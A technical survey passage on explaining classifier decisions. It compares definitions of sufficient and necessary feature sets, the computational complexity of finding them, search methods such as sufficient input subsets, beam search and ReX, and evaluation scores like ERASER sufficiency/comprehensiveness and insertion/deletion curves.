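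The result also depends on which fillings are allowed. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, give an example with three real numbers. The classifier outputs 1 if x1 is between 0 and 2 and 4·x1 is at least x2 + x3, and the input is again (1, 1, 1). If a hidden feature can take any value, all three features are needed; setting x3 to 10, for example, changes the output. If the filling may differ from the input by no more than 1 in total, x1 alone is sufficient because x2 + x3 cannot exceed 3, so the fraction hidden rises from 0 to 2/3. Restricting the fillings makes short explanations possible, but they hold only for inputs close to the original.

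### A high probability of the same answer

Requiring agreement on every filling gives a single freak value as much weight as all the ordinary ones. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, relax the requirement. They call S a δ-relevant set if

P(same answer | S visible) ≥ δ

where the hidden features are independent coin tosses. In the reading example, a short piece gets the answer "read" unless both coins come up 0, so {x1} has a probability of 0.75. With δ = 0.75, this one feature is sufficient and the fraction hidden is 2/3. Any higher δ requires a second feature and brings the fraction back to 1/3. At δ = 1, the test is the same as requiring agreement on every filling.

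Wäldchen and colleagues state their definition for yes-or-no functions. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) extends it to classifiers in general. Bassan and colleagues allow the random values to come from any chosen distribution, and this choice, like δ, can determine whether a set passes. If new threads and known authors each appear 40% of the time instead of 50%, the probability for {x1} is 1 − 0.6², or 0.64, and the set no longer passes at 0.75.

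When hidden features are filled at random, revealing another feature can make a sufficient set insufficient. For example, a short follow-up by a known author, (1, 0, 1), gets the answer "read". With only x1 visible, the chance of "read" is 0.75. Revealing that the piece is a follow-up lowers the chance to 0.5, because the answer then depends only on whether the author is known. So x1 alone is sufficient at δ = 0.75, but x1 and x2 together are not. This cannot happen under the strict test, which checks every filling, because revealing a feature only removes fillings to check.

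### Sufficient in the data

Statisticians use the word in another sense, which concerns the labels in the data. The visible part is sufficient if the hidden features would add nothing to a prediction of the label y:

p(y | x_S) = p(y | x) for every label y

Suppose the reading classifier is always right and the three features are independent coin tosses in the data. The user reads 75% of all short pieces and 100% of those like our example. The most likely class is "read" in both cases, but the probabilities differ, so {x1} is not sufficient in this sense, while {x1, x2} is.

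Now suppose that in the data every short piece has a known author, and every piece by a known author is short. Each fact then implies the other, so the known author alone becomes sufficient, and the fraction hidden is 2/3. The classifier has not changed, and with fill 0 it would answer "skip" if it received only the author. The equation uses the true label instead of the classifier's answer, so a feature can count as sufficient even if the classifier would answer differently given that feature alone. Replacing y with the classifier's answer ties the test to the model, but the result still depends on which features occur together in the data.

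### Hiding the features themselves

To test whether a set is necessary, a researcher hides it and leaves the rest of the input visible. The set is necessary if the classifier's answer changes. Fong and Vedaldi's deletion game is a search for small necessary sets, and their preservation game is a search for small sufficient ones.

With fill 0, hiding x1 changes the reading input to (0, 1, 1) and the answer to "skip", so x1 is necessary by itself. Hiding x2 gives (1, 0, 1), and the answer is still "read" because the author is known. Neither x2 nor x3 is necessary by itself, but hiding both gives (1, 0, 0) and "skip", so the pair is necessary as a group. With fill 1, no set is necessary, because hiding any part of the input leaves it unchanged.

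Necessity also has an every-filling version, in which a set is necessary if at least one filling of it changes the answer. Ignatiev and colleagues call the minimal sets of this kind contrastive explanations, because they explain why the classifier chose one class and not another. A bank customer might prefer such an explanation, since it names columns whose values would have to be different for the decision to change. In *Why this and not that?*, Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025) develop a logic for such questions that includes a version with the smallest sets instead of minimal ones.

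Although x2 is not necessary by itself, it belongs to {x1, x2}, which is a minimal sufficient set. *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (2022) calls any feature in such a set "relevant". Relevance is a weak property. *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* (2025) points out that so many features can have it that it may not be enough to rank them. In the admissions example, all four features are relevant and none is necessary by itself. Shih and colleagues' table of decisions shows that the student would still get in after losing any one qualification, but would be rejected after losing any two except the pair of exam and first-time application.

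### Why sufficient and necessary sets overlap

In the reading example, the minimal sufficient sets are {x1, x2} and {x1, x3}, and the minimal necessary sets are {x1} and {x2, x3}. Each sufficient set shares a feature with each necessary set, as is true for all classifiers under the every-filling test.

Every sufficient set S shares at least one feature with every necessary set N. Suppose they had no feature in common. Then hiding N would leave all of S visible. A sufficient set stays sufficient when more features are visible, so no filling of N could change the answer. But N is necessary, so some filling does change it, which is a contradiction.

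Drawing on Reiter's work from the 1980s on diagnosing faults, Ignatiev and colleagues prove the stronger result that the minimal sufficient sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal necessary sets, and vice versa. A hitting set for a collection of sets contains at least one member of each. The complete list of one kind is therefore enough to work out the other. For the admitted student, the three sufficient sets give five necessary pairs: work experience with each of the other three features, and grades with either the exam or the first-time application. These are the same five pairs that lead to rejection in the table of decisions.

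The theorem also exposes a slip in the paper that proves it. Ignatiev and colleagues state that "short" and "new thread" form the only abductive explanation for our reading example. If so, each of the two features would be a hitting set, and changing the new thread to a follow-up would be enough to make the user skip the piece. But under the tree's rules, the user still reads a short follow-up if the author is known, so "short" and "known author" form a second explanation. The slip doesn't affect the theorem.

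The overlap is guaranteed only if sufficient sets stay sufficient when more features become visible. Random filling can break this condition, as the follow-up (1, 0, 1) showed. At δ = 0.75, {x1} is sufficient for that input. But hiding x3 lowers the chance of "read" to 0.5, so {x3} is necessary, and the two sets share no features.

With a fixed fill, too, a part can be sufficient and the label can still change when other words are replaced. Watson and colleagues report an example from their film-review network, which correctly labelled the shortened sentence "you better choose paul verhoeven even watched" negative. The label was still negative when a placeholder replaced every word except "choose", so "choose" was sufficient under this fill. Yet replacing only "better" turned the label positive. Someone given "choose" as the explanation may therefore wrongly conclude that the other words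 did not matter.

### Redundant evidence

Sufficiency and necessity differ most when the input repeats the same evidence. For example, a classifier might receive ten features, all equal to 1, with hidden features replaced by 0. If it outputs yes when at least one feature is 1, any single feature is sufficient and the fraction hidden is 0.9. But no feature is necessary by itself, because the output changes only when all ten are hidden. If the classifier instead outputs yes only when all ten features are 1, every feature is necessary by itself, the whole input is the only sufficient set, and the fraction hidden is 0.

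Both rules take one line to state, and neither is obviously harder for a person to understand. Their scores are at opposite ends of the scale because the first classifier needs only one of ten pieces of evidence, while the second needs all ten. So a high fraction hidden may reflect repetition in the input.

The same thing happens in real images. Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2024), in *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*, studied a network that detects bleeding in brain scans. In the scans they show, the small sufficient sets covered one or two of the bleeds but never all, because one clear bleed was enough for the network. The necessary sets covered at least part of every bleed. A doctor who saw only the sufficient set might think the network had missed the other bleeds. The necessary set corrects that impression, but it is larger and does not show that one bleed would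 have been enough.

Carter and colleagues deal with redundancy by looking for several sufficient sets. After finding one, they hide it and search the rest of the input for another, stopping when what remains no longer supports the decision. Hiding all the sets together therefore changes the decision, so their union is a necessary set. In a beer review that a network rated positive for aroma, they found three separate groups of words, each sufficient by itself.

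Because the groups cannot overlap, this method can miss alternatives that share a feature. In the reading example with fill 0, it would find either {x1, x2} or {x1, x3} and then stop, because no group without x1 is sufficient. It would report only one group, although both are sufficient.

### Combining the two tests

Wang, Mardziel and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretations*, apply both ideas to attribution maps, using the deletion curve to test necessity and the insertion curve to test sufficiency. Their example is a model that outputs the larger of x1 and x2 and ignores x3. All three features equal 1, and hidden features are set to 0. One map ranks the features x3, x2, x1, and another ranks them x1, x3, x2. When we hide features from the top of each ranking, the output falls only at the third step for both maps, so they score equally on necessity even though the first map ranks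 the irrelevant x3 highest. When we reveal features from the top, the second map restores the output in one step and the first takes two.

The opposite happens with the reading classifier. The rankings x1, x2, x3 and x2, x1, x3 both restore the answer after two features, but hiding features from the top of the ranking changes the answer after one feature for the first ranking and after two for the second. Using only one test would therefore miss the difference between rankings in one of the two cases. On image networks, Wang and colleagues found that no attribution method they tried was best on both tests.

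They also require scores to be proportional to effects, so for 2·x1 + x2 at (1, 1) the first feature should get twice the score of the second. All of this assumes one fixed fill value, typically zero. They also set aside interactions between features, which is a limitation because x2 and x3 in the reading example matter mainly as a pair.

Watson and colleagues replace the fixed fill with what they call a context, a probability distribution over inputs that the user chooses. They then define two probabilities for a condition c and an answer y:

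sufficiency = P(answer is y | c holds)

necessity = P(c holds | answer is y)

These are the precision and recall of a rule that predicts the answer y whenever c holds. If the context is three independent coin tosses, the reading classifier answers "read" for three of the eight possible inputs:

| Condition | Sufficiency | Necessity |
|---|---|---|
| x1 = 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| x2 = 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| x1 = 1 and x2 = 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
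| x1 = 1, and x2 = 1 or x3 = 1 | 1 | 1 |

The third row is a complete explanation of why the classifier answered "read" for our input, but it covers only two-thirds of the inputs that get this answer. The last row covers them all, which is useful information that no single sufficient set provides. Necessity here measures how much of the classifier's behaviour across the context a condition accounts for, whereas necessity by hiding depends on what would happen if we hid a feature of this particular input. Judea Pearl's causal definition, which Watson and colleagues recover as a special case, is closer to necessity by hiding, since it depends on whether the outcome would have been different without the factor.

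The numbers change with the context. If 90% of pieces start a new thread, the necessity of the third condition rises from 0.67 to 0.95, because few of the pieces the user reads are follow-ups. The framework makes this dependence explicit, but the user chooses the context.

In a test on credit data with a threshold of 0.9, Watson and colleagues' method always found conditions that met the threshold, while Anchors, an older method that looks for sufficient rules, missed it on 14% of the samples. Their method should do well by this measure because it checks every subset of features. Checking every subset also means the method suits tables with a few columns, and they write that images would need substantial preparation first.

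Bharti and colleagues measure how far a set of features is from being sufficient and from being necessary, then search for a set of limited size that keeps both distances small. Let f_S be the classifier's average output when S is visible and the other features are replaced by random draws from a reference distribution. Let f_0 be the average output when every feature is hidden. The distance from sufficiency is |f(x) − f_S|. The distance from necessity is |f_R − f_0|, where R is the rest of the input, which stays visible when S is hidden. A set is therefore fully necessary only if hiding it returns the average output to f_0.

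With coin tosses for the hidden features, f_0 is 0.375 in the reading example, and the distances are:

| Set | From sufficiency | From necessity | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| {x1} | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.19 |
| {x2} | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.56 |
| {x1, x2} | 0 | 0.125 | 0.06 |
| {x2, x3} | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.44 |
| {x1, x2, x3} | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best single feature is x1, and {x1, x2} and {x1, x3} tie for the best pair. Neither pair is fully necessary, because the remaining feature still raises the chance of "read" from 0.375 to 0.5. In experiments on income data, the best set of columns changed considerably with the adjustable weights of the two distances.

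Bharti and colleagues also prove a version of the overlap result for these distances. Suppose a sufficient set and a necessary set each have a distance of at most ε, and the sufficient set stays within ε as more features become visible. If the two sets shared no feature, hiding the necessary set would leave an output within ε of both f(x) and f_0. That is impossible if f(x) and f_0 are more than 2ε apart, so in that case the sets must overlap.

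Hiding part of an input can return the output to its no-information level without changing the classifier's answer. In the brain scans, the fill was an average image, for which the network's output was about 0.64. Hiding every bleed in one scan lowered the output to that level, so the set of bleeds was necessary by their definition. But if an output above 0.5 counts as bleeding, the answer would still be "bleeding". By the simplest test of sufficiency, that the top class stays the same under a fixed fill, even the empty set would then be sufficient, because hiding the whole scan would not change the answer.

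The reference distribution also matters here. Suppose the classifier outputs the true average label for each input, and the random draws follow the true distribution of the hidden features given the visible ones. Then a small distance from sufficiency means that the visible part predicts the label almost as well as the full input, which connects their definition to sufficiency in the data. The connection is lost with any other distribution, and in practice researchers have to approximate the true one with a generative model.

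A realistic generator can also put back the evidence that the mask removed. Bharti and colleagues trained a network to recognise smiles in photographs of celebrities. The mouth was sufficient, since faces generated around it still counted as smiling. But when they hid the mouth and kept the rest, the generator added a new smile, because the eyes and dimples still suggested one. They had to hide those too before half of the generated faces lacked a smile. A classifier that used only the mouth could therefore give the same answer after the mouth was hidden, and the test would wrongly suggest that it did not need the mouth.

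## How the smallest sufficient part is found

To find the largest fraction of an input that a classifier can do without, we need the smallest sufficient set. For the loan classifier, a program can try all 32 sets of columns. A photograph divided into 49 patches has about 563 trillion sets, and testing them all at a million per second would take almost 18 years. Researchers therefore use searches that find a small sufficient set but cannot guarantee that it is the smallest. If a search finds 10 patches that pass the test, the smallest set has 10 patches or fewer, so the reported fraction hidden, 39/49 or about 0.80, is a lower bound on the true maximum.

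### Why exact search is hard

A clever method might avoid trying every set. Complexity theory studies when this is possible, based on how fast the work grows with the size of the problem. A method runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below a fixed power of the size, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions in which every "yes" has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time. With a fixed fill, "Is there a sufficient set of at most 10 patches?" is in NP, because the set itself is the proof and checking it takes one run of the classifier. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete. A polynomial-time method for any of them would give one for all of NP, but nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists.

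In the class coNP, a "no" answer has a short proof. The question "Does this set guarantee the answer for every filling?" is in coNP because a single filling that changes the answer proves that the set does not guarantee it. The class Σ₂ᵖ contains questions that combine the difficulty of finding a set with that of checking it, such as "Is there a set of at most k features for which no filling changes the answer?" Even someone who guessed the right set would still have to solve a coNP problem to confirm it.

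Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compared three types of model with yes-or-no features, using the every-filling test:

| Question | Weighted sum | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set sufficient? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient set of at most k features? | polynomial | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
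| How many fillings give the answer 1? | #P-complete | polynomial | #P-complete |

(#P is the counterpart of NP for counting problems.)

The smallest sufficient set is easy to find for a weighted sum, because we can rank the features by how strongly they support the answer and keep the top k. The reading classifier can be written as a weighted sum, since it answers "read" exactly when 2·x1 + x2 + x3 is at least 3. For the input (1, 1, 1), x1 has the largest weight. If only x1 is visible, the other features are at worst both 0, so the total is 2 and the answer is "skip". No other single feature could do better. With x1 and x2 visible, the total is at least 3, so the smallest sufficient set has two features, and finding it took only two checks.

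Barceló and colleagues propose that one type of model is more interpretable than another if questions like these are computationally easier to answer for it. By this measure, trees and weighted sums both rank above neural networks for finding the smallest sufficient set, but which of the two ranks higher depends on the question. These results describe the worst case. Although the problem is NP-complete for trees in general, *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) reports exact smallest sufficient sets for trees trained to recognise the digit 1 in MNIST.

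For neural networks, the difficulty also depends on how sufficiency is tested. Bassan and colleagues prove that finding the smallest set is NP-complete with a fixed fill and Σ₂ᵖ-complete when the set must withstand every filling within a given distance of the input. With random filling, the problem is at least as hard as any in the class NP^PP. Wäldchen and colleagues, who had proved a similar result for yes-or-no functions, attribute the NP part to the number of candidate sets and the PP part to checking whether a set keeps the answer with probability at least δ, which can require an exact count of the fillings that keep it. In practice, 10,000 random fillings are enough to estimate this probability to within about one percentage point, but sampling doesn't reduce the number of candidate sets.

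Even finding a set close to the smallest is hard in general. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest, where d is the number of features and α is any positive number. The whole input is already within a factor of d, so a fast method can guarantee little improvement over showing everything. Bassan and colleagues prove the same limit for neural networks with a fixed fill. A search may still do well on ordinary photographs, but there is no general way to tell how close its result is to the smallest set.

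### Minimal sets are easier, but not always small

Under the every-filling test, a program can find a minimal set by starting with all features visible and hiding them one at a time, putting a feature back if the remaining ones are insufficient without it. The result depends on the order in which the program hides features. For the admitted student in the previous section, hiding work experience first leads to a minimal set of three features, while hiding the first-time application and then the exam leads to the set of two.

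This procedure needs only one check per feature, which is quick for a decision tree. For random filling, *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) gives polynomial-time methods that work on trees and several other types of model but meet a weaker goal. The sets they find are "locally minimal", meaning that removing any single feature makes the set insufficient, although removing several at once might still leave a sufficient set.

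For neural networks, even confirming that a set is minimal can be hard. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) defines an explanation as a set that is sufficient across a chosen collection of situations and contains no smaller set that is. According to Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Chockler and Halpern observed that computing an explanation exactly is equivalent to a DP-complete problem. A DP question is whether an NP condition and a coNP condition both hold. Confirming a minimal set under the every-filling test has this form. The coNP condition is that no filling changes the answer while the set is visible. The NP condition is that, for each feature in the set, some filling changes the answer once that feature is hidden too.

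### Hiding one feature at a time

Carter and colleagues call their search method "sufficient input subsets". It starts with the full input, tries hiding each visible feature in turn, and keeps hidden the one whose absence leaves the class probability highest. It repeats this until every feature is hidden. It then reveals features in reverse order, starting with the last one hidden, until the probability reaches the threshold τ.

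For the loan applicant, with hidden features replaced by their averages, the method hides years in the job first, because they count against approval, and then age, debt, income and late payments. With τ = 0.7, it reveals late payments (p = 0.60) and then income (p = 0.73), and stops because p is now above τ. For a weighted sum like this one, the method is guaranteed to find a smallest sufficient set.

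The search took 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15 runs of the classifier. The same search would take 307,720 runs for a 784-pixel digit and about 1.26 billion for a 224-by-224-pixel picture. The runs within one step can be done in parallel, but Bassan and colleagues note that methods of this kind often have to shrink the input first.

Carter and colleagues advise against stopping as soon as the probability falls below τ, although this would save computation, because the probability can recover as more features are hidden. Their full procedure guarantees that no single feature can be dropped from the result without making it insufficient, and that no smaller set it tested was sufficient. It can still miss a much smaller sufficient set that it never tested.

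For example, suppose a classifier gives the review "dreadful waste of time" a 0.97 probability of being negative. It gives 0.95 to "waste of time", 0.90 to "dreadful" alone or with only part of "waste of time", and 0.10 to anything else. The method hides "dreadful" first because that leaves 0.95, while hiding any other word leaves 0.90. With τ = 0.8, it stops there, since hiding another word would lower the probability to 0.10. It returns "waste of time", and the score, which is the fraction of words hidden, is 0.25. Keeping only "dreadful" would have scored 0.75. The method finds "dreadful" when it hides "waste of time" and searches again, but a researcher who counted only the first set would report a third of the possible score.

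The alternative is to reveal features in the order an attribution map ranks them until the probability reaches τ. Carter and colleagues tried this on beer reviews with several standard maps, and the resulting sets were significantly larger than those found by their own method. The classifier was the same, so the difference in the fraction of the input hidden came entirely from the search method.

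### Building up from patches

Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, divide each photograph into a 7 by 7 grid of patches and add patches to an empty picture. They call a set of patches sufficient if it brings the class probability to at least 90% of its value on the full picture. If the full picture gets 0.80, for example, the set must reach 0.72.

Their main method is a beam search, which develops several candidates at once. With a beam of three, it works like this:

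1. An attribution map ranks the 49 patches, and each of the top three becomes a candidate.
2. The program makes 15 copies of each candidate and adds a different high-ranking patch to each copy.
3. It runs the classifier on all 45 copies and keeps the three with the highest class probability.
4. It repeats the last two steps until the candidates reach the 90% threshold.

A wider beam explores more combinations but takes longer. On one graphics processor, the average time per photograph was 11 seconds with a beam of three and 28 seconds with a beam of 15.

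The search found a sufficient set of 10 patches or fewer for about 80% of the 50,000 photographs in the ImageNet validation set. Sets of the same size taken directly from two standard attribution maps, Grad-CAM and I-GOS, were sufficient for only about 50%. Shitole and colleagues also found that replacing black fill with a blurred version of the photograph made small sets sufficient more often. They suspect that the sharp edges of black patches lower the classifier's confidence.

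Square patches limit how small the result can be, since a whole patch has to stay visible even if only one corner is useful. Rathore and Tadepalli (2025), in *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, kept the beam search and the 90% rule but replaced the patches with superpixels, which are groups of neighbouring pixels that look alike. Superpixels follow the outlines of objects better, and Rathore and Tadepalli could match them to body parts such as a bird's head or wing, but the smallest unit is still a region rather than a single pixel.

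### ReX

*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) describes ReX, a program that starts with large regions of an image and divides them until it can rank individual pixels. ReX needs only the classifier's outputs, whereas the beam search also needs an attribution map.

The method first divides the picture into four parts and tests masked copies that show different combinations of them. It then gives each part a score called responsibility. *You Only Explain Once* (2023) states that a part that is enough by itself gets 1, and that if the smallest sufficient combination has five parts, each gets 1/5. Suppose a dog's head lies across the two upper quarters of a photograph. If neither quarter is enough alone but the two together restore the answer "dog", each gets a responsibility of 1/2.

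ReX next divides the parts in the successful combinations into smaller ones and tests those in the same way. A single division might cut through an important detail, so by default the program repeats the process 20 times from different random divisions and combines the results into a map of each pixel's responsibility. Finally, it starts from a blank picture and adds pixels, from most to least responsible, until the classifier gives the original class again.

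According to *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026), the number of runs grows at most in proportion to 2^s·n·N, where s is the number of parts in each division, n is the number of pixels and N is the number of starting divisions. Doubling n doubles this limit but roughly quadruples the work of hiding one pixel at a time.

The final set is sufficient for the chosen fill, because ReX has tested it, but it may not be minimal. Suppose ReX ranked the reading classifier's features in the order x2, x3, x1. With fill 0, the classifier would give its original answer again only after all three were visible, although either x2 or x3 could then be hidden again without changing it. Computing the exact responsibility ranking is itself NP-complete, so ReX has to use an approximate one.

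In tests by Chockler and colleagues, ReX left an average of 3% to 5% of the picture visible, less than any other method they tried that uses only the classifier's outputs. They argue that shrinking such small sets further would not be useful, which is reasonable if the aim is to show someone the important part of a picture. But if the size is used to score the model, the difference between 4% and 2% matters, because one model would seem to need twice as much of the picture as another.

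ReX and the beam search also use different criteria for success. Kelly and colleagues, who used ReX to compare fifteen image models, object that the beam search's 90% rule does not guarantee that the classifier keeps its original answer. If the full picture gets "dog" with a probability of 0.30, a set that reaches 0.27 passes even if "wolf" now gets 0.40. This cannot happen when the original probability is above 0.56, because 90% of it is then more than 0.5. ReX requires the original class to come first but sets no minimum probability, and Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier's confidence in ReX's sets is sometimes very low. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) later added definitions that require a minimum confidence.

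### Training the classifier to show its sufficient set

All these methods search again for every new input. In sufficient subset training, Bassan and colleagues instead train a classifier to output a sufficient set along with its answer. For each input, the network produces the usual class probabilities and a number between 0 and 1 for every feature. The set consists of the features whose number is at least 0.5.

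During training, the program hides the other features and runs the network a second time. The loss has three terms:

loss = prediction error + λ · disagreement + ξ · size

The disagreement term is large when the masked input produces a different answer from the full one, and the size term is the sum of the feature numbers. Hide-and-Seek similarly penalizes visible features, but its seeker receives only the masked input. In the method described here, the answer comes from the full input, and the masked run tests whether the chosen features support it.

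Bassan and colleagues compared the trained networks with Anchors and sufficient input subsets, which they applied to ordinary networks. They tested each set by using an attack, a search for small changes to the hidden pixels that would alter the answer. "Passed" is the share of pictures for which the answer survived:

| Pictures | Method | Share visible | Passed | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
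| MNIST | Anchors | 8.98% | 97.51% | 0.11 |
| MNIST | Sufficient input subsets | 2.35% | 98.08% | 4.34 |
| MNIST | Sufficient subset training | 1.42% | 99.28% | about 0.000001 |
| CIFAR-10 | Anchors | 20.88% | 86.47% | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Sufficient input subsets | 0.87% | 84.64% | 195 |
| CIFAR-10 | Sufficient subset training | 12.99% | 90.43% | about 0.00001 |
| ImageNet | Anchors | 20.29% | 88.94% | 119 |
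| ImageNet | Sufficient input subsets | 0.15% | 77.32% | 262 |
| ImageNet | Sufficient subset training | 0.46% | 80.88% | about 0.0001 |

The speedup is very large, but the second run doubles the computation needed for training. Bassan and colleagues also attacked the hidden pixels while training these networks, which adds more computation. Accuracy rose by 0.15% on MNIST but fell by 1.96% on CIFAR-10 and 4.7% on ImageNet.

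The sizes are harder to interpret. On ImageNet, the trained network left an average of 0.46% of the picture visible, but about one set in five failed the test. A failed set is not sufficient, so it does not show that the rest of the picture can be hidden, and an average that includes failed sets can overstate how much can be hidden. A set that passes may also be insufficient, because a stronger attack might have changed the answer. The attack also changed each hidden pixel by at most 0.12, so the hidden part still resembled the original picture.

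Bassan and colleagues trained the same kind of network on MNIST with a stricter fill, putting zeros in the hidden places. The network left 23.69% of the picture visible, compared with the 1.42% reported above.

The trained network did not always find the smallest sets. On film reviews, with hidden words replaced by a placeholder, it left 28.96% of the text visible, and 98.05% of its sets passed. The sufficient input subsets method left 22.57% visible, and 97.89% of its sets passed, but it took 15 seconds per review, while the network took about a thousandth of a second. Anchors left 1.12% visible, but only 39.6% of its sets passed.

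The result also depends on the weight ξ. As Bassan and colleagues lowered it towards zero on MNIST, the visible share approached 50%. They think this is because the feature numbers hardly moved from their random starting values, about half of which were above the threshold of 0.5. A visible share near 50% would then reflect those starting values rather than how much of the digit the network needs.

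### Several sets in one picture

One picture can have several sufficient sets, so even a perfect search would not determine which one to report. Kelly and colleagues show several separate sets that ReX found in a photograph of a peacock, and Rathore and Tadepalli found three for a picture of a bird called a bee-eater.

It is unclear how often a photograph has more than one separate sufficient set of patches. Shitole and colleagues report an average of 1.87 sets per photograph with no patches in common, and give two as the most common number. But another of their tables lists only one such set for 79% of the photographs, and they cannot both be right. Even by the lower figures, about 18% of the photographs had at least two separate sets. When sets were allowed to share one patch, the reported average rose to 4.51. These counts include only the sets the search found, so the real numbers may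 be higher.

Suppose a photograph of 49 patches has three separate minimal sets, of 5, 8 and 12 patches. The fraction hidden is 0.90, 0.84 or 0.76, depending on which set the search returns. Each value is correct for its set, but only 0.90 is the maximum. To show every set that is enough by itself, we have to keep 25 patches visible, and the fraction falls to 0.49. A second classifier with only the set of 5 patches would also score 0.90, even though hiding one of those patches might change its answer, while the first classifier would still have two other sufficient sets.

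Shitole and colleagues therefore show up to three sets of patches together in a graph they call a structured attention graph. Each set is at the top of the graph with its class probability. Below it are the sets left after removing one patch, then two, and so on, and a branch ends when the probability drops below 40%. In one example, the classifier had labelled a photograph of a seashore "shopping cart" because of a fence. The probability was above 83% with the fence and its reflection visible, and 52% with the fence alone. The reflection alone was not enough. Reporting only the fraction of the image hidden would have given the size of the visible part without showing how the fence and the reflection combined to produce the label.

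## Formulas that score sufficiency and necessity

Sufficiency is a yes-or-no property once a researcher has chosen a fill and a threshold. Researchers usually want a number to grade explanations or models, so they measure how much the class probability changes when they hide part of the input. Several formulas are in common use, and they can rank the same two masks differently.

Take an invented classifier that reads a ten-word film review and gives the label "positive" a probability p of 0.90. With every word hidden, p is 0.50. Mask A keeps two words and mask B keeps five:

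| Mask | Words visible | p, visible words only | p, the other words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| B | 5 | 0.88 | 0.20 |

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven collections of texts in which people had marked the evidence for each label. Their benchmark includes two scores that need only the classifier and the mask:

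sufficiency = p(full text) − p(visible words only)

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(other words only)

A low sufficiency score is good because it means little was lost by hiding the rest of the input. Comprehensiveness measures necessity, so a high score is good because it means the classifier depended on the visible words. Mask B is better than Mask A on both, with a sufficiency score of 0.02 compared to 0.18 and a comprehensiveness score of 0.70 compared to 0.30.

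Both scores can range from p(full text) − 1 to p(full text), which for this review is −0.10 to 0.90. A negative sufficiency score means the classifier was more confident with the visible words alone than with the whole text. Some researchers reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better, so readers have to check which version a paper uses.

B does well partly because neither formula counts the visible words. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) notes that comprehensiveness naturally rises and sufficiency falls as the selected share of words grows. Showing the whole review would give a sufficiency score of 0, better than either mask. But comprehensiveness does not always rise. Hiding the whole review lowers p only to 0.50, for a score of 0.40, while hiding B's five words lowers it to 0.20. The other five words must contain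 some criticism, and a mask scores highest on comprehensiveness if it selects all the praise and none of the criticism.

DeYoung and colleagues control for length when they grade attribution maps. They either keep as many words as people marked on average in that collection, or average the scores over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. In a ten-word review, only the last three percentages amount to at least one word. Suppose that one map ranks A's two words first and B's other three next, and that hiding the top word alone lowers p to 0.75. Hiding the top one, two and five words then lowers p by 0.15, 0.30 and 0.70, an average of 0.38. Because every map is scored at the same sizes, a map can't score better by selecting more words, but the average no longer shows whether A or B is the better mask.

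The scores also need a baseline. On film reviews, LIME, which estimates each word's effect from many altered copies of the text, had an average comprehensiveness of 0.187 and a sufficiency of 0.093. Random rankings had 0.058 and 0.330, so LIME was clearly better than chance. On a collection of factual claims, ranking words by attention, the weight the network puts on each word, gave a comprehensiveness of 0.037 and a sufficiency of 0.122. Random rankings had 0.034 and 0.122, so attention was no better than chance on sufficiency.

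### Insertion and deletion curves

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed the insertion and deletion curves from the first section as a test for image explanations, with the class probability as the measure. The score is the area under each curve, which lies between 0 and 1. A high score is good for insertion and a low score is good for deletion.

With the same map as before, and straight lines between the known points, the review gives these curves:

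| Share of words inserted or deleted | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p, insertion | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| p, deletion | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

Møller and colleagues subtract the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single score, which is 0.36 in this example. Masks A and B are two points on the same curves, so these scores evaluate the ranking but not where to cut it to make a mask. *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues, 2022) builds on the insertion area in its completeness and soundness scores, which test whether masks can support wrong labels as well as the right one.

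Petsiuk and colleagues use a different fill for each curve. For insertion they start from a blurred picture, because an oval region on a plain canvas might look like a balloon to the classifier. For deletion they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can often guess a small blurred region from its surroundings. Starting from a blur raised the insertion scores of every method they compared, so these scores are not comparable with scores that start from a plain canvas. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that even the ranking of attribution methods is highly sensitive to the fill. The stopping point also varies. According to *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023), most researchers continue to the last pixel, but some stop at 3.6%, 30% or 50%.

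*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharper maps do better on deletion and more spread-out maps do better on insertion. It argues that deletion is more trustworthy because the test begins with the real picture and stays close to it at first, while insertion begins with a blank one.

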